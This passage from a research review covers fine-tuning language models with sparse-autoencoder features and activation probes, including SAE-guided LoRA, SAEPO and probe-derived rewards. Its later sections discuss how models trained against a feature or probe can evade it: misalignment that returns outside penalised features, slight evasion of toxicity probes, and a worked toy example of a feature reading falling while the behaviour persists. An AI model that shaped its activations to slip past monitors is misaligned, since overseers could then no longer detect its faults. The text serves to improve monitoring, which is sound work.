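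These methods all require someone to identify the harmful feature first. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to avoid that step by assuming that an unwanted trait, such as a persona, appears consistently across the training examples.

### Features as a guide to what to reinforce

Other methods use features to direct learning instead of blocking it. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2026) uses safety-related SAE directions to initialize the weights that LoRA adds. Training only 0.2% of the parameters gave safety rates of up to 99.6%. As the results on safety data showed, a high safety rate means little without the rate at which the model refuses harmless prompts.

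GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, including tokens in the good steps of a wrong answer. *SAEPO* (2026) instead adjusts each token's advantage using the differences between the features of correct and incorrect rollouts for the same question. The reward still comes from checking the final answer. On mathematics and programming tasks with three models, SAEPO had higher average accuracy than both GRPO and a related algorithm.

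*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) goes further and takes the reward itself from a model's activations, using probes rather than an SAE to read them. One set of probes finds claims in Gemma 3 12B's answers that are probably false. The model then decides whether to keep, retract or correct each claim, and other probes score the retractions and corrections.

The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but most of that came from correcting answers as the model wrote them. Training alone accounted for 10 points. The main attraction is the low cost. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,000 using a large model with web search.

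### Whether a trained-against feature remains a good gauge

A common objection to these methods is that a measure becomes less reliable once training optimizes against it. A developer who later uses the Chinese feature to monitor code-switching may miss some cases, because SASFT trains the model to lower the feature's activation, and the model can do that while still switching into Chinese.

Suppose a feature reads activations along the direction (1, 0), while later layers respond to Chinese along (0.8, 0.6). An activation of (5, 0) gives the feature a reading of 5 and the later layers a signal of 4. If training moves the activation to (0, 6.7), the feature's reading falls to 0 while the signal stays at about 4. The model is as likely to write Chinese as before, but the feature no longer shows it.

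Something similar seems to have happened when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass through the data. Misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze all the layers after the penalized one, so it didn't depend on changes to those layers. Replacing the penalized layer's activations with the original model's during generation removed the misalignment. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through that layer, but outside the 20 blocked features.

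A new search of the same layer found other features that could control the misalignment. Adding them to the penalty kept misalignment lower in a repeat run. A developer who watched only the original 20 features could have missed the misalignment.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, provide evidence on both sides. They trained linear probes to detect toxic responses from Gemma 3 1B's activations, then used the probes in two ways. In the first, a probe picked the most and least toxic of five responses to each prompt, and they trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. For comparison, they also had an ordinary text classifier pick the responses instead of the probe. After training, they measured how well several kinds of probe still detected toxic responses.

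| Judge of the training responses | Toxic responses | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three methods reduced toxic responses, which the original model gave 23% of the time. The probes remained accurate after the model was trained against them, and were more accurate than after training with the text classifier.

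In the second approach, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added a probe's toxicity estimate to the loss. This penalty barely reduced toxic responses, from 38% to 35%. The probes used in training had an AUC between 0.942 and 0.958, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, which suggests that the model learned to evade them slightly. Newly trained probes reached 0.957 to 0.973, so the model still contained the information needed to detect toxicity.

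These results come from one training run per method and 100 test prompts, so the gap between 11% and 14% is only three responses. Toxicity is also a fairly easy test because it is visible in the text. Wehner and Fritz cite less reassuring work by Gupta and Jenner, who found that models can learn to evade linear probes during reinforcement learning, although some other types of probe were harder to evade.

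The contrast between their two approaches suggests that it matters how a feature or probe is used in training. With a penalty, the training signal passes through the feature or probe into the activations and pushes them directly toward a lower reading. When a probe only chooses between finished responses, the model learns from the text, without a direct signal to change its activations.

Prasad and colleagues rely on a similar separation. Their reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes. After training, the probes selected good corrections just as well when reading the trained model's activations as when reading the frozen copy's. Prasad and colleagues caution that this might change with further optimization.

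By this reasoning, the repetition feature should still work as a measure of repetition, because the Qwen team used it only to produce text, not in the loss. SASFT is riskier because it does put its feature in the loss. Deng and colleagues tested it by looking for Chinese characters in the output, so its reported success doesn't depend on the feature. But they don't report whether the feature still rises before the remaining switches to Chinese. If it doesn't, developers would need to find a new feature to warn of them.

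Developers who train against a feature should measure success by the model's output wherever they can. For faults that don't show in the output, they can keep some features or probes out of training and look for new ones afterwards, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did. Held-out features and probes at the same layer may fail together, so some should come from other layers.
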